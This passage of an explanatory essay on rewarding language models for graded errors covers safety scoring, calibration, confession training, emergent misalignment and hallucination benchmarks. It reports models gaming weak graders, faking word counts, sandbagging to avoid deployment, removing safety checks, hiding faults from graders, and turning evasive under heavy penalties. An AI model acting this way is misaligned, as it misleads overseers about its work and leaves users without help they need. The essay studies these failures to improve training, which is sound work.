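| Explains how to produce the gas | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Because the helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, a severe violation with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful the response is. A safe refusal also gets no reward unless it helps in some way. Minor violations reduce the reward without eliminating it, so small differences in scoring can change the order. If the grader gave the third response 0.8 for safety, its reward would be 0.72 and it would rank above the list of products to keep apart.

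In both controlled experiments and comparisons of released models, Yuan and colleagues found that the new training made models safer, especially on requests that could serve both good and bad purposes. The remaining failures were less severe, and the models were considerably more helpful. But the new method changed several things at once, including what the graders looked at, so it's unclear from the results how much the severity scale contributed.

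Their scores measure policy violations, but the same formula could rank wrong answers. A dose of 255 mg might get 0.95 for safety, and one of 2,500 mg would get 0. However, the formula cannot rank two grave errors. A tenfold overdose and a hundredfold one would both get a reward of 0, as would a harmless response with no helpful content.

### Who decides how bad an error is

Someone has to supply the weights, and experts often disagree about them. In the New Zealand study, between two and six clinicians rated each wrong option. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Tweed and colleagues used the median rating, and chose the more unsafe level when the median fell between two. They note that a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near-agreement might have been higher. They still recommend more reviewers,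 and perhaps discussion among them, before such ratings are used for anything important.

The dental examiners had been trained and judged actual work, but a second examiner confirmed only 111 of the 280 critical errors they reported, or 40%. For minor errors the figure was 23%, so severity seems to have helped examiners agree, though not nearly enough to rely on a single examiner. The exam counted an error only if at least two examiners had recorded it.

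*How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* shows how much such a rule can matter for language models. Three raters scored each model's responses, and the researchers flagged a response as potentially harmful if any rater gave it a low score for accuracy or safety. Only one rater did so in each flagged case, so a rule requiring two would have flagged none of these responses. A developer who used the verdicts for training would therefore penalize either all of the flagged responses or none of them, depending on how the votes were combined.

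Disagreement over weights changes the recommended action only when the model's confidence lies between the resulting thresholds. Suppose one clinician says that a wrongly given 2,500 mg is ten times as bad as a wrongly given 250 mg, and another says it is three times as bad. The model should recommend the larger dose only at 91% confidence or more under the first weighting, and at 75% or more under the second. At 60% confidence, it should recommend 250 mg under both weightings. At 80%, it should recommend 250 mg under the first and 2,500 mg under the second.

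Weights also depend on who sets them. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl warn that subject experts can overemphasize a very small part of their field, and that licensing officials would rather fail a qualified candidate than pass an unqualified one. An AI company may have similar reasons to prefer caution, since a harmful answer can make the news while a needlessly vague one rarely does, even when it leaves a user without the dose information they needed.

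### Grave errors are rare, and caution is easy to learn

Giving an error more weight has no effect on training until the model makes that error. If a model gave highly unsafe answers as often as the New Zealand students did, about once in 220 responses, only 7% of groups of sixteen responses would contain one. Average scores can also hide such errors. In 2025, OpenAI's model o3 scored 60% on HealthBench, but counting only the worst of sixteen responses to each conversation lowered its score by about a third.

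GRPO makes the problem worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the size of a penalty in any group with only two different rewards. If fifteen responses give the right dose and one gives an overdose, training discourages the overdose no more than it would a harmless slip. Leaving out the division lets more harmful errors count for more again, but a single response mistakenly labeled as a grave error could then distort training badly.

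In groups with more than two rewards, a heavy weight can have a side effect on milder errors. Take two responses of 250 mg, which is right and scores 1, one of 25 mg, which is too weak to work and scores 0, and one of 2,500 mg:

| Penalty for the overdose | Advantage of 250 mg | Advantage of 25 mg | Advantage of 2,500 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.43 | −1.73 |

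With the heavier penalty, the overdose lowers the group's average so much that training reinforces the useless 25 mg dose. Training would reinforce a vague response that scored 0 just as much, so a penalty meant to prevent overdoses can teach a model to be evasive, even on a question it usually gets right.

The penalties may also make evasion the best policy. Elkan points out that a model never needs to give an answer if some other answer has no higher penalty in every possible case. If "ask your pharmacist" is never penalized and a dose is penalized only when wrong, a model can do no better than to send every patient to the pharmacist. The designer therefore has to penalize the unhelpful answer too. For the smudged prescription, the best dose has an expected penalty of 0.6, so the model should refer the patient if the penalty for delay is lower than that and recommend 250 mg if it is higher.

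Students respond to such incentives too. Tweed and Wilkinson randomly gave 210 medical students different instructions for an optional test. Fourth-year students chose "don't know" more often and gave fewer wrong answers than under ordinary marking when the instructions warned them about unsafe options, even without a penalty. The effect was larger when they also stood to lose marks. Fifth-year students, who knew more, answered in much the same way whatever the instructions. A developer could similarly try describing the possible harm in a language model's prompt before putting a heavy weight into the reward.

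## Honesty beyond the graded answer

The fourth-year students who chose "don't know" more often after a warning may have become more honest about the limits of their knowledge, or they may only have learned which answer was safest on that test. Similarly, a language model that learns in training to write an accurate number in a confidence field, or to decline when the prompt mentions a penalty, may be no more honest about anything else.

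### What calibration leaves out

Honesty is harder to measure than accuracy or calibration. Roughly, a model is honest if what it writes about an answer agrees with the information it has about that answer, including how it produced the answer.

A model that is right 60% of the time and writes "60%" beside every answer is calibrated, but a pharmacist using it can't tell which answers to check. If the model can't distinguish its good answers from its bad ones, "60%" is all it can honestly report. But if it can distinguish half of the questions, where it has a 95% chance of being right, from the other half, where it has a 25% chance, writing "60%" everywhere withholds useful information. The Brier score penalizes this, because the average penalty is 0.24 for writing "60%" everywhere and about 0.12 for writing the two true probabilities.

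A model can also be honest but badly calibrated. For example, it might have 90% confidence in answers that are right half the time, and report that confidence faithfully.

Scoring rules for confidence don't assess how the model arrived at an answer. Suppose a doctor asks for a dose based on a child's weight, but the file doesn't contain the weight. The model copies 250 mg from an old prescription and writes "250 mg, calculated from body weight, 80% sure". If copied doses are right 80% of the time, the stated confidence is accurate, and the Brier score doesn't penalize the false claim about the calculation. The doctor would still want to know that the model copied the dose, especially if the child has grown since the old prescription.

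### Rewarding an admission

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduced a method aimed at this kind of concealment. After the model answers, a system message asks for a second output, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether it satisfied each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgments. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score trains only the confession. Nothing in the confession changes the answer's reward. Damani and colleagues separated rewards in much the same way, using the Brier score to train the stated confidence but not the answer.

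With invented rewards of 1 and 0, the child's dose might be scored like this, assuming that the grader of the main answer doesn't notice the copying and the judge of the confession rejects a false denial:

| Answer | Confession | Answer's reward | Confession's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies 250 mg, says it was calculated | admits the copying | 1 | 1 |
| Copies 250 mg, says it was calculated | repeats that it was calculated | 1 | 0 |
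| Says that the weight is missing | reports this accurately | 0 | 1 |

An admitted fault ranks above a concealed one, as intended. But a model that copies and confesses gets more total reward than one that says the weight is missing. Confessions therefore don't discourage the copying, and OpenAI presents them as a way to detect bad behavior, not to prevent it. If a developer used them to lower the answer's reward, training would again encourage the model to hide its faults.

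Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model gains less by lying in its confessions than by tricking the grader of its answers, even if it can fool the judge of its confessions too. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, tricking the grader has the higher expected reward. A false denial might also get past the judge half the time, but the model can easily support an admission by pointing to the trick. Honesty has the higher expected reward as long as the judge accepts true admissions more often than false denials. The argument is weakest for faults that leave no trace, where a denial is hard to disprove and an admission is hard to support.

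OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure appears to include responses with nothing to confess, so it doesn't show how often the model failed to confess when it had misbehaved. That rate would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of its responses, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

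In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to score both the main answers and the confessions. The task was to write sentences of prescribed lengths, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence to suggest that it had twelve words. The judge missed more and more of these failures in the main answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure. Word counts are a favorable case, because a judge can easily confirm a miscount once the model points it out.

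Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model failed to detect its mistake. This suggests that the model rarely hid mistakes deliberately, but it also limits how well confessions can expose factual errors. A model that assigns a 99% probability to a wrong dose of 2,500 mg will probably not report an error when it recommends that dose. The reader will get no warning from its stated confidence either, unless training has corrected the 99%.

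Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say plainly that the behavior had caused it to miss an objective, instead of saying it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, in which the model learns that a score above 50% will prevent its deployment. After training, it often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit.

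They also compared confessions with a model's written reasoning as evidence for a monitoring program. The monitor often did worse with confessions, though confessions are poorly suited to some of the tests, which measured the influence of a hint or bias rather than wrongdoing. Because confessions have a fixed structure, they may also miss kinds of misbehavior that nobody thought to ask about, but they work even when the model writes out no reasoning. All these experiments were small by OpenAI's standards.

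### Models trained to give bad advice

Rewarding some wrong answers more than others could also affect how a model behaves on tasks unrelated to the questions being scored. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on examples of insecure code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training on ordinary wrong advice.

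In one study, researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For every question, they generated a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one, then trained separate copies of GPT-4o to imitate each kind. To measure misalignment, they used 44 unrelated prompts and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained only on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned in this way.

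Training on subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than training on obvious ones. The measurement may explain part of this difference, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the researchers classed as incoherent and replaced with new samples. The two groups also misbehaved differently, and the models trained on subtle errors were less likely to recommend illegal acts.

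"Subtle" here means hard to notice, not necessarily close to the truth. An obvious error might be telling people never to see a doctor, while a subtle one contains technical detail and sounds professional. A recommendation of 2,500 mg, a tenfold overdose, would be subtle if it came with a plausible explanation. The comparison therefore doesn't show that near-misses like 255 mg are especially dangerous to train on.

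Wang and colleagues explain the effect through personas. A model learns to imitate many characters, including malicious ones, from its original training text. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens that character and the rest of its behavior too. They found directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to such characters. Pushing GPT-4o along the strongest one, which they call the toxic persona, made it misaligned, and pushing misaligned models the other way reduced their misalignment.

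Later work supports this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar directions in four openly available models. Strengthening just one of them made models that had been behaving well give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the source of these directions and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the directions before any harmful training, so they are less likely to be merely a by-product of it.

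A model can become misaligned even when only part of its training data is bad. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared with 25% wrong answers. With insecure code, mild misalignment appeared at 75%. The toxic persona was already more active with 5% bad data, before the behavioral tests detected anything. A little further training on good data reversed most of the misalignment. After 35 short training steps on secure code, the misaligned model had almost stopped giving misaligned answers, and correct health advice worked nearly as well.

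Errors that people had made naturally were much less harmful. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on material such as poor answers to mathematics questions and vulnerable code from real projects, less than 1% of its answers were misaligned, excluding versions of the model that had become incoherent. An ordinary calculation mistake may not suggest a malicious author the way systematically bad advice does.

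### Copying an error or losing less for it

In most of these experiments, the model learned by imitation, which makes every wrong answer in the training set more probable. Training that gives a wrong answer a lower penalty can instead make that answer less probable. For example, if a group of responses includes the correct dose and the partial credit for 255 mg is small, GRPO still makes this near-miss less likely, though it discourages an overdose more.

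If every answer in a group is wrong but partial credit scores some higher than others, GRPO makes at least one wrong answer more likely, just as imitation would, unless the baseline has a floor like CoRPO's.

Reinforcement learning can cause misalignment when it rewards wrong answers. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and the model became more misaligned as training went on. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. The misalignment was stronger in a version of the model without safety training.

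That grader rewarded answers for being wrong, whereas a sensible graded reward gives higher scores to answers that are closer to correct, and the highest to a fully correct one. If the persona account is right, this difference should matter a great deal, because a malicious character is a good explanation for advice that scores higher when it is worse, but a poor one for an answer of 255 mg scoring higher than 2,500 mg. But the experiments rewarded either accuracy or inaccuracy, so they don't test partial credit directly.

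A graded reward is more worrying when a model can earn it by cheating. One version of o3-mini learned to trick the tests for its programs in about 80% of attempts, while a comparison version with a stricter grader almost never did. Both scored zero on the main measure of misalignment, but the version that learned to cheat was more likely to claim it had answers that required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in its way. The programs that printed "0" for partial credit and were labeled a "draft" were a milder form of the same cheating. A developer who gives partial credit therefore has to look for deception outside the scored task, even if accuracy and the usual safety tests look fine.

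### How deployed models handle not knowing

Developers rarely disclose their training rewards, but anyone with access to a finished model can measure how often it answers when it should decline. The best-known test of this is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The model has no search tools and is prompted to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

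A second model sorts the responses into four categories. If the question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place and the answer is 24.8, then "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The fourth category is for responses that give no answer. The main score is

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The test subtracts as many points for an error as it adds for a correct answer, so the break-even chance of being right is 50%. A partially correct answer scores 0, the same as an abstention. The test therefore ranks near-misses above other errors only if they are accurate but lack detail. An answer of 255 mg would presumably be marked incorrect if the correct answer were 250 mg.

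Artificial Analysis also reports what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + declined)

This rate is the number of questions a model answered wrongly divided by the number it failed to get right. It differs from the share of the model's answers that are wrong. A model that always answers, and never gives an answer that counts as imprecise instead of wrong, has a rate of 100% even if it is right 99% of the time.

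Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 3,000 private questions in the new version. The table uses results from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy follows from its net score and hallucination rate, and the share of wrong answers follows from the other columns.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Net score |
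|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |

The following month, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than Astra. So among leading models in late 2026, the rate ranged from 4% to 59%.

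The best of the three models in the table depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest accuracy, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score. If an error lost nine times as many points as a correct answer earned, Argon would score about 29, Carbon about 16 and Opus about −90. The models might decline to answer more often if the prompt stated that penalty, as the models in Kalai and colleagues' experiments did to some extent.

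A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. In an earlier snapshot of the results, Artificial Analysis listed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate, 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models in the original study. Models with equal knowledge can also differ in how often they decline to answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a different test, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B matched the facts in the same share of responses, 38.8%, but Llama hallucinated in 30% and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama declined more often.

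Artificial Analysis (2026) also uses the test in its overall ranking of models, giving accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate 5%. This formula discourages guessing more than the net score does, even though accuracy has the larger weight. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, and declines 25. It then answers ten of the declined questions and gets six right. Its net score rises from 25 to 27, but its hallucination rate rises from 50% to 66%, and its contribution to the overall ranking falls from 7.5 points to 7.3. Most of the leaderboards that Kalai and colleagues surveyed gave no credit for declining, so this one gives developers an unusually strong reason to train models to decline.

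### What the rates cannot reveal about training

The rates don't support the conclusion that Google penalized wrong answers in training and OpenAI didn't. The test prompt includes an instruction to decline when unsure, so a low rate may partly reflect how well a model follows instructions. The test also doesn't record confidence, so a wrong answer may be a wild guess or one to which the model assigned a probability of 99%. A penalty for errors would affect these two cases very differently.

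The figures also depend heavily on the questions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave that model a rate of 15% on the older version of the test and 4% on the revised one, while GPT-6 Astra's rate only went from 51% to 50%. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% on OpenAI's own measure, then 2% later that day. Rates of 2% on one test and 50% on another can both be accurate, but neither describes the model's honesty in general.

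Even a perfectly measured rate wouldn't reveal how the model was rewarded. Developers can make a model more cautious by penalizing errors, but also by showing it examples of abstention, adding hidden instructions or checking answers before releasing them. The same reward can also lead to different rates. With the same reward for abstaining, Jha and colleagues' Granite model declined some multiple-choice medical questions but no open-ended mathematics problems. To find out how a reward affects honesty, a developer has to train copies of one model with different rewards and compare them on tasks that none of the rewards covered.
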